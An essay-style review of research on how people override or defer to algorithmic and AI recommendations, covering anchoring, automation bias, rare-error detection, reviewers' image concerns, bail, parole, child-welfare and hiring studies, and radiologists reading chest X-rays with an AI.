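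*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues studied it in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half judged it afterwards.

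In the third case, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing the AI's wrong answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. But this advantage largely disappeared when participants had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. Only 43.2% of those who had judged first then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first must have given up a correct answer.

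Of the 150 participants, only 25 ended up with the AI's wrong assessment, while 58 reached the right one. The other 67 settled on "medium", halfway between the AI's answer and the one that the statements supported. Counting only the 25 who accepted the AI's answer would therefore have missed most of the harm.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used a scale from 0 to 100 for participants' own judgements. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's assessment was "high probability of guilt", people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, and those who had seen the AI's assessment gave 28. Judging first again did not improve the decisions people made when they could see the AI's assessment. About 30% of each group were right on all three cases that the AI got wrong.

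The doctors in the kidney trial, by contrast, almost never gave up a correct first answer. They were working in their own field, while Agudo and colleagues tested lay people, so expertise may protect against anchoring.

Experienced professionals may pay little attention to an AI's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2021–22. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which came from one of two similarly accurate models, picked at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, yet showing the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers were wise to give the scores so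 little weight.

Agudo and colleagues suggest changing the roles as well as the order. A person would decide, the AI would point out possible errors, and a second person would settle disagreements. The German screening program works roughly this way when the system sends a radiologist back to a suspicious image.

### Accepting what the machine proposes

Checking a recommendation takes much more effort than accepting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* explains that people weigh the likely benefit of thinking harder against the effort required. If the recommendation looks plausible, they may stop looking for evidence against it. This can produce automation bias, although people may also accept a human colleague's advice to save effort.

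Sele and Chugunova's experiment isolates the effect of an estimate's source, because the human and algorithmic estimates for each pupil differed by at most two percentiles. Participants who could adjust the estimates were equally likely to change either kind. When they did, they changed the human ones by about 0.9 percentiles more, compared with a typical change of about 11. So they deferred slightly more to the algorithm, but most of their behaviour did not depend on where the estimate came from.

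These participants changed 63% of the estimates, which made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the estimates unchanged.

Participants also intervened less on the estimates that most needed correction. Sele and Chugunova classified the worst quarter of estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was small. The pattern was the same for human and algorithmic estimates.

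The participants may have had no way of finding the worst errors, because they saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used. The largest errors probably concerned pupils whose results were surprising given those facts, such as a pupil with an unpromising profile who did very well. Nothing in the profile would then have pointed to the error, so looking more carefully would not have helped. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low estimates alone, which may explain why they did slightly worse than if they had chosen at random.

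The experiment therefore gives good reason to worry about reviewers without private information. It is weaker evidence about experts who can see something the AI can't, and it tested students with a simple statistical model rather than specialists with a current AI.

### When errors are rare

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a *signal detection* task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among many harmless cases. Signal detection theory shows why reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, even if they look just as carefully.

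Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, by two standard deviations, but some correct ones look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides every output above a certain level of suspicion and always replaces a wrong output with a right one. A reviewer who wants as few errors as possible must raise that level as errors become rarer, because more of the suspicious-looking outputs are then correct. With normally distributed impressions, the best possible results are:

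| AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-change rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, but it can still be the wrong choice if missed errors are especially harmful. When the AI errs on 2% of cases and missing an error is 49 times as harmful as spoiling a correct output, this reviewer should catch 84% of errors and accept spoiling 16% of correct outputs.

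Radiologists show the same tendency when they look for cancer. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added cancer cases to the normal workload of a practice with 14 radiologists, but cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. The study measured missed cancers rather than missed AI errors, but finding a rare fault in an AI's work is a similar kind of search.

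People may also stop looking carefully. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. As the AI became more accurate, participants were faster and more often right overall, but they accepted more of the boxes that surrounded the wrong letter. Those who overestimated the AI's accuracy were also much worse at finding letters it had missed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

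A recent failure can restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee AI agents, which carry out whole tasks rather than answer single questions. Some tasks contained a silent defect, one with no obvious sign. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, the reaction that makes people distrust a good AI after one error may also make them check its next piece of work.

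An organisation could plant known errors in a reviewer's workload so that errors seem less rare. In the signal detection example, adding 89 planted errors to 1,000 outputs with 20 real ones would raise the error rate the reviewer sees from 2% to 10%. The reviewer would then catch about nine of the real errors instead of three, but spoil about 18 correct outputs instead of two. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 2.8 times as harmful as a spoiled output. Planted errors could help more with real reviewers than in this example, because real reviewers' attention may have lapsed and planted errors could restore it.

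Rewarding people for finding targets may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that it weakened the effect of rarity. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

### When relying on AI looks bad

A reviewer can know that the AI is probably right and still override it, because agreeing too often might look like laziness or a lack of skill. Almog tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 American freelancers with experience of similar work. Each labelled 50 blurred pictures, choosing from 16 categories. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and, if it differed, could keep their own or switch. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chance of a second job at double the pay.

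The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the job with the same AI.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
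| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the answers differed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't become better at choosing when to switch. To check this, Almog took the results of workers whose reliance was hidden and cancelled 14% of their switches at random. This reduced their accuracy gain from the AI to almost exactly that of the workers whose reliance was visible.

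The workers seem to have mainly feared looking unsure of themselves. Almog let each worker choose one quality to be praised for in their public feedback. When the feedback would not mention AI use, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of workers who expected it to show whether they had relied on AI more than average.

Almog later asked some of the rehired workers to score one another, and paid them more if the person they were paired with did well. They still penalised reliance. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36.

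Such a penalty lowers the level of confidence at which a worker overrides the AI. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the probability that the AI is right. If evaluators penalise reliance, this cut-off falls by the amount of accuracy the worker would give up to avoid one more switch. With an AI that is right 85% of the time and a penalty of 36 percentage points, the cut-off falls from 85% to 49%. A worker who is 60% sure then keeps their own answer even though the AI is more likely to be right.

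The formula exaggerates the shift, because two different answers can't be 85% and 60% likely. Both probabilities must fall once the worker sees the disagreement. Suppose the 16 categories are equally common, the errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the other categories. By Bayes' theorem, the AI's answer then has about a 70% chance of being right and the worker's 19%. Switching to the AI's answer would raise the chance of being right by 51 percentage points, which outweighs the penalty. On this calculation the cut-off falls only to about 71%, so the penalty distorts the decisions only of workers who were already fairly confident.

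Reassurance does not easily remove workers' concerns about their image. Half the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record, but they relied on the AI just as little as the other half. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. Hiding reliance from the people who appraise reviewers is more promising, since workers did better when it was hidden. An organisation can still keep the data to study its overrides.

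Experts also have reason to worry about how their errors look. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being the patient in a video of an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. The technician made either two errors or none, and corrected any errors with the help of a reference book, an AI they had called on, or an AI that monitored the scan automatically. Every scan ended successfully. In a combined analysis of this study and an earlier one of academic advisers, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including trust and willingness to use the expert again, but did not detectably change trust in the AI.

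Viewers did not rate the technician lower for using AI. They rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician called on it and 4.6 when there was no AI. The difference between the last two ratings could be due to chance. In academic advising, the ratings were similar in all three arrangements. Viewers apparently objected to the errors rather than to the AI's help, which gives experts a reason to resist a correction that reveals a mistake. The study didn't directly test whether experts resist such corrections, because the technician always accepted them and the AI was always right.

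### When the reviewer can't learn who was right

Experience should correct many of these mistakes, but only when reviewers learn the outcome, and often they learn it only if they act. A surgeon who removes a suspicious growth finds out whether it was cancer, while one who leaves it alone may not. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) analyses a reviewer in this position, who updates their opinion of the machine after each outcome they see. Because the stakes are high, the reviewer tries to make the best decision for the current patient and doesn't follow the machine just to test it.

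A simplified example shows how learning can fail. Suppose an AI recommends operating on patients who look healthy to the surgeon. The surgeon thinks the AI is equally likely to be good, in which case 60% of these patients have the disease, or poor, in which case 10% do. The surgeon therefore puts the chance of disease at 35%. If operating is worthwhile above 30%, the surgeon accepts the first recommendation. If this patient turns out to be healthy, the surgeon's estimate of the chance that the AI is good falls from 50% to 31%, and the estimated chance that the next such patient has the disease falls to 25%. The surgeon then overrides every recommendation of this kind and never sees another outcome that could change their mind.

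Even if the AI is good, there is a 40% chance that the first patient will be healthy. So the surgeon may permanently reject a good AI after one unlucky case, despite reasoning correctly and having no prejudice against machines.

Under some conditions, the reviewer in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Under others, the reviewer never decides whether it is better and keeps overruling it regularly, without ever ignoring it completely. Persistent overriding is therefore not always a sign of algorithm aversion, and more experience of the same kind won't necessarily stop it. The reviewer needs outcomes from cases where they did not act, which an organisation can collect through follow-up or by checking a random sample.

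### Explanations, displayed confidence and forced reflection

There is little evidence that explaining the AI's answer helps reviewers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports no effect for explanations that show similar examples or the features that mattered most to the AI. This agrees with the average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. Explanations can even lead reviewers to accept more wrong answers, perhaps because they make right and wrong answers alike sound well supported.

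Explanations can help when they make an AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to the sentence in a contract that supports an AI's claim might meet this condition, but a list of influential variables often leaves the reviewer with as much work as before.

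Showing reviewers the AI's confidence has not reliably helped either, perhaps because they must compare it with a sound estimate of their own accuracy. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often reported high confidence after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct this overconfidence.

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by having them judge the case first. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people who judged first accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers about the ingredients of meals. But judging first did not improve final decisions in Agudo and colleagues' own experiments or in the GPT-4 trial, so the evidence for it is weak.

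Another version asks reviewers to explain why the AI might be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that this reduced over-reliance more than giving people explanations did, but that people disliked the most effective versions. These methods can also fail in professional decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person study in which three such methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and did especially little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

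Warning reviewers that the AI can err may be worth trying because it takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical experts, and experts may already know that the AI can err.

Many experiments on these remedies measure only how often people accept wrong answers, but a remedy that makes reviewers more sceptical may also make them reject more right ones. Suppose forced reflection raises the share of AI errors that a reviewer corrects from 40% to 50%, and the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change from 3% to 5%. If the AI errs on 25% of cases, the final error rate falls from 17.3% to 16.3%. If it errs on 10%, the final error rate rises from 8.7% to 9.5%. With these figures, forced reflection increases final errors when the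 AI's error rate is below about 17%.

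## Overrides in courts, public services and hiring

In laboratory experiments, researchers can score every override because they know the right answers, but courts and employers usually don't know them. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

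Most of the evidence comes from bail decisions in the United States. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is over, and many courts show the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on AI in judicial decisions and find that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, with very little machine learning. They cite an earlier review of six bail tools, in which the tools gave a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court a higher score than one who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Results from these courts therefore show what happens when judges override a weak predictor, and may not apply to a much stronger one.

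### Why released defendants are a misleading sample

The algorithm can be scored by counting how many of the defendants it would have released got into trouble, but only among those whom a judge also released.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, 20 of whom would offend if released. A perceptive judge overrides it and jails ten of the 100, including eight of those who would offend. Of the 90 who are released, 12 offend, or about 13%. Anyone who evaluated the algorithm using only these 90 people would put its failure rate at 13% instead of 20%, and would wrongly credit it with the effect of the judge's decisions.

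We can't learn much about whether judges outperform an algorithm by assuming how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the result depends too heavily on the assumption. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested two extreme assumptions on the records of 62 bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if every jailed defendant would have behaved well, and none did if every one would have misbehaved.

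### How random assignment fills the gap

The records come from a large mid-Atlantic city and cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the algorithm's scores, its recommendation and the facts behind them, along with private information such as the details of the charge or a note that the defendant was homeless. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

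Angelova and colleagues first separate how strict a judge is from how well she predicts risk. A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release fewer people, which is a policy choice rather than a prediction. So if a judge releases 85% of defendants, they compare that group with the 85% the algorithm scores as least risky. If more of the judge's group miss court or are rearrested, her choice of whom to release was worse than the algorithm's.

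The next step is to find out how the algorithm's 85% would have behaved, including those whom some judges jailed. In this city, the shift rota largely determines which judge hears a case, so among people arrested at the same time and place, each judge gets much the same mix of defendants. If one judge released everyone with a score below some cut-off, their misconduct rate would be the true rate for that whole group, and it would also apply to the other judges' defendants below the same cut-off.

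When no judge releases everyone in a group, the researchers estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group by extending the trend across judges with different release rates. In an invented example, if judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct from 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%, extending the line to 100% gives 14% for the whole group. In the real data, the method gives 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

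Angelova and colleagues repeat this for many score cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate in the data. They then compare each judge with the algorithm, correcting for luck because some judges had a few hundred cases or fewer.

The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. To test this, the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and, for everyone else, made the assumption most favourable to the judges. Their main result hardly changed.

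### What the judges' overrides did

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if the same number of people had been released at random.

Allowing for statistical error, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could plausibly be as low as 78%. The share who did worse than a lottery is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

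A judge can do worse than a lottery only by jailing people who are safer than average. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, or about 13.2 per 100 defendants overall. If releasing everyone would have raised that to 14.7, the 17 in 100 who stayed in jail would have added only 1.5, a misconduct rate of about 9%. The jailed defendants were apparently safer than the released ones, though the 9% is rough because a small error in the 14.7 would change it a lot.

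Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would also have raised the number of incidents from 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants. Whether releasing everyone would justify the additional incidents depends on how much harm detention does.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm, but the statistical error is large enough that the true number could be zero. Some differences in skill are real, however, since judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

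Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The criterion for the high-skill group was lenient: it included every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. As a group, these judges still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points higher. Part of that gap may be due to chance if the study used the same cases to group the judges and to calculate their misconduct rates.

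The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that was the only clear result among many characteristics tested, so it could be a coincidence.

High-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ mainly in how they used private information. The researchers built a model of each group's habits, which used the same facts as the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. The two models did about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. But high-skill judges did better than the model of their habits, so whatever else they considered helped them. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have improved by applying their habits consistently and ignoring everything else.

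Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They also let unrelated cases influence their decisions. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually released the person arrested. High-skill judges showed no such drop. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

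The high-skill judges may also have done better because they more often required the people they released to accept supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from the conditions rather than from choosing whom to release, and a court could get the same benefit by adding them to the algorithm's choices.

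Fewer judges outperform a better algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, misconduct fell by another 0.4 points and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

### A randomised trial with the opposite result

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a similar tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment, and found that it did worse alone than the judge did. The tool scores defendants on their age and criminal record. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The study randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation in each of 1,891 cases.

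Randomising which cases come with a recommendation is another way to deal with selective labels. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without the recommendation and 1,000 with it, assigned at random. In the first group, the judge lets 700 people go without bail, and 560 of them behave well. In the second, the judge lets 720 go, and 580 behave well. In both groups, 140 misbehave. Nobody knows how many of the people who had to post bail would have behaved well without it. But because the cases were assigned at random, the total number of people who would behave well without bail, *N*, is about the same in both groups. The judge demanded bail needlessly from *N* − 560 people in the first group and *N* − 580 in the second, so the recommendation prevented about 20 errors, whatever *N* is.

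In the real trial, the recommendation made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate. The judge overrode the tool in 24.5% of the cases in which the judge saw its recommendation. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30.1% of cases.

Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool decided no cases by itself in the trial. In most disagreements, though, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge didn't demand it, so the records show how the defendant behaved. The outcome is missing only in the 7% to 9% of cases where the tool would have recommended a signature and the judge demanded cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst the tool could have done in those cases, which gives a range for its error rate.

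Even at the favourable end of the range, following the tool would have meant needless bail for more people than under the judge's decisions. Whether the tool is worse overall depends on how harmful needless bail is compared with failing to require bail from someone who then commits misconduct. With only violent crime counted as misconduct, the judge was clearly better if needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as the other error. With only missed court dates counted, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the results were inconclusive.

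They also estimated when the judge should simply follow the tool, and found that this was only in extreme cases, where the scores for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Even then, following the tool was guaranteed to cut the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The calculation favours the judge, because it switches to the tool only where the tool would be better under the worst assumptions about the missing outcomes.

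The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the tool, was also harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 is a 2024 model and was given a short prompt, so this is poor evidence about what current models could do with a full case file. The trial's results are also provisional because they cover only about 40% of enrolled cases.

### How both results can be true

Override rates were similar in the two places. When shown the tool's recommendations, the Wisconsin judge overrode 48% of those for bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. The city's judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. Yet the city study found that most judges' overrides did harm, while the Wisconsin study found that the judge was better than the tool.

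The main reason is probably that the studies test different things. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they test only how well it ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the tool's recommendations unchanged, so they also test its threshold for recommending cash bail. The tool was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. Only 5% of defendants had a new violent offence on record, so if the aim is to prevent violence, most of those recommendations were bound to be unnecessary.

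An invented example shows that the same judge can do better on the second comparison and worse on the first. Of 1,000 defendants, 150 would offend. The tool puts 150 people in its high-risk band, 50 of whom would offend, and 200 in its medium band, 40 of whom would. It recommends bail for both bands. The judge demands bail from 150 people, 30 of whom would offend.

| | Bail demanded from | Offenders missed | Needless bail | Total errors |
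|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 150 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Tool as designed | 350 | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| Tool, high-risk band only | 150 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The judge is right to override this tool often, because it is too strict. But the court would do even better to change the tool's threshold and then follow its recommendations. Nobody has tested whether this would work in Dane County.

The city's results cover 62 judges of varying skill, while in the Wisconsin trial one judge decided cases both with and without the recommendation. That judge could have been as good as the few good ones in the city, and may also have learned more at the hearing than the city's judges did from their reports.

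### When a recommendation shares the blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky's law to separate this effect from that of the information an algorithm provides. Pretrial officers there had long been able to tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the risk calculation stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

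Before the change, 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. That share then rose by about 15 percentage points, while the share for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, did not rise in the same way. For defendants just below the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%.

However, the same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the rise might have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions near the boundary by 30% to 40%. It also raised lenient decisions by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low-risk.

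Most judges already knew the risk level, so a recommendation that only conveyed risk should have changed little. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Suppose that money bail always keeps a defendant in jail, and that a judge expects to be hurt four times as much by a released defendant's crime as by detaining someone. This judge demands bail when the risk of misconduct exceeds 25%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 50%. The judge would then release a defendant with a 35% risk, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

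The explanation fits the results, but Albright didn't measure blame. Judges may also have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason.

If Albright is right, recommendations push judges toward following them, whether they favor release or detention. A judge who released someone against a recommendation to detain would take more blame than if there had been no recommendation. The judge may therefore accept bad advice to avoid looking reckless. The freelancers in Almog's experiment instead overrode good advice because they feared looking dependent on the AI. In both cases, the override rate partly reflects what reviewers expect other people to think of them.

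It also matters who sets the threshold. Kentucky recommended leniency for about 90% of defendants, when judges had been granting it to 32%. The legislature could have set a much stricter threshold with the same risk scores, so it was using the algorithm to tell judges how lenient to be.

More lenient bail did not necessarily reduce incarceration. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that reforms introducing risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. Some of the Kentucky defendants would have paid the bail and been released anyway. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

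### Parole officers who chose closer supervision

Georgia's parole officers decide how closely to supervise people after prison. An algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Officers can override the recommendation in either direction. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores lay near the boundary between two levels. Officers overrode 26% of the recommendations, more often to increase supervision than to reduce it.

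The selective labels problem is milder here. Everyone in the study had left prison, so the records show whether each person was arrested again, but only under the level of supervision they got. The raw rearrest rates within three years are 62% where the officer followed the algorithm, 55% after an override towards closer supervision and 63% after one towards lighter supervision. These groups aren't comparable, because people whose officers chose closer supervision had more past arrests for violence, fewer for drugs, and had served longer prison terms.

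To get round this, Assamidanov and Powell use the random assignment of officers to parolees. They conclude that overrides towards closer supervision reduced reoffending, and that overrides towards lighter supervision had no significant effect. (Powell works for the department that supervises the parolees.)

The first finding could occur even if officers are no better than the algorithm at choosing whom to watch. Closer supervision may reduce reoffending for almost anyone near the boundary, in which case the department could get the same result by lowering the algorithm's threshold. A fair test would give the algorithm the same number of extra places in closer supervision and see whether its choices prevented as many arrests as the officers' did. The second finding suggests that officers can save some effort without much harm, although a study can miss a real increase in reoffending.

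### Wrong scores in child welfare, and hiring tests

A software fault allowed researchers to test whether reviewers notice errors. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

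This test avoids the problem of selective labels, because the researchers could tell that a score was wrong without knowing what later happened to the child. It shows that experienced staff can catch some errors caused by faulty data, but not whether they would improve on correctly calculated scores, which the bail studies examine. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if reviewers are better at noticing that a score doesn't match the case than at predicting what people will do.

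The evidence from hiring is less favourable to overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied managers who received applicants' results on a job test and could hire against its advice. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study, managers who often overrode the test ended up with worse hires overall. Comparing managers doesn't require knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. If managers overrode the test because they had spotted something it missed, those who did so more often should have had better staff. The result is an average, so it doesn't rule out a few managers with good judgement, like the few good judges in the bail study.

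### Aims that the algorithm does not measure

Officials and managers can reply that they were pursuing a different goal from the one the algorithm was built for. A judge who releases a risky defendant may be thinking of the defendant's children, and a manager may prefer someone who will do excellent work for a year to someone who will stay for three. If so, their overrides would look like errors only because the researchers measured the wrong outcome.

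The reply is weakest for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. Judges there may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims is exceeding their authority. Judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but 91% did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind by its cost to society. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the algorithm did. Those judges tended to be more accurate, so the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. At least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

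Ben-Michael and colleagues answer the objection only in part. They vary the relative harm of the two kinds of error, which allows for judges who consider needless bail worse than missed offenders, or the reverse, but not for judges with aims unrelated to the defendant's future conduct. The objection applies less to Albright's study, which measures what judges did rather than whether they were right.

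In the Georgia study, the unmeasured aim is to use officers' time economically. An officer who moves someone to closer supervision may prevent an arrest but has less time for other parolees, and rearrest rates among the parolees who got extra attention don't include that loss. At the child-welfare hotline, staff must weigh the danger to a child against the harm that an investigation does to a family. The comparison of displayed and correct scores doesn't depend on how they strike that balance, and it doesn't show whether they strike it well.

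The objection is strongest for sentencing and university admissions. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of a new crime, so a sentence that departs from a risk score need not be a mistake. Admissions officers in the field experiment by Lee and colleagues gave the models' scores very little weight, and they were also choosing among several legitimate aims. An institution that wanted to score overrides in such settings would first have to state its aims and how much each one counts, then record how well each decision served them.

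## Overrides in medical diagnosis

Medical researchers can often avoid the missing outcomes that hamper research on bail and hiring. They give doctors old scans or written cases for which the right answers are already settled, then score every override. Most experiments on doctors and AI work this way. But a doctor who reads a stored X-ray knows that a mistake won't harm a patient. A few studies follow the care of real patients instead, where the right answer is often unknown.

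### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read stored chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not use, so only the radiologists could take them into account. For each possible finding, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

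The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives a probability for each finding but no explanation. Before they started, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and saw 50 examples of its output.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists to estimate the probability of each finding. They counted a finding as present if the average estimate was above 50%. A reading therefore counted as accurate if it agreed with the panel, which could be wrong. The results were similar when the researchers determined the correct answers in other ways.

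Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI gave the first a higher probability about 85% of the time. That made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' would have reached 88%.

Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were no more accurate on average, even though the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

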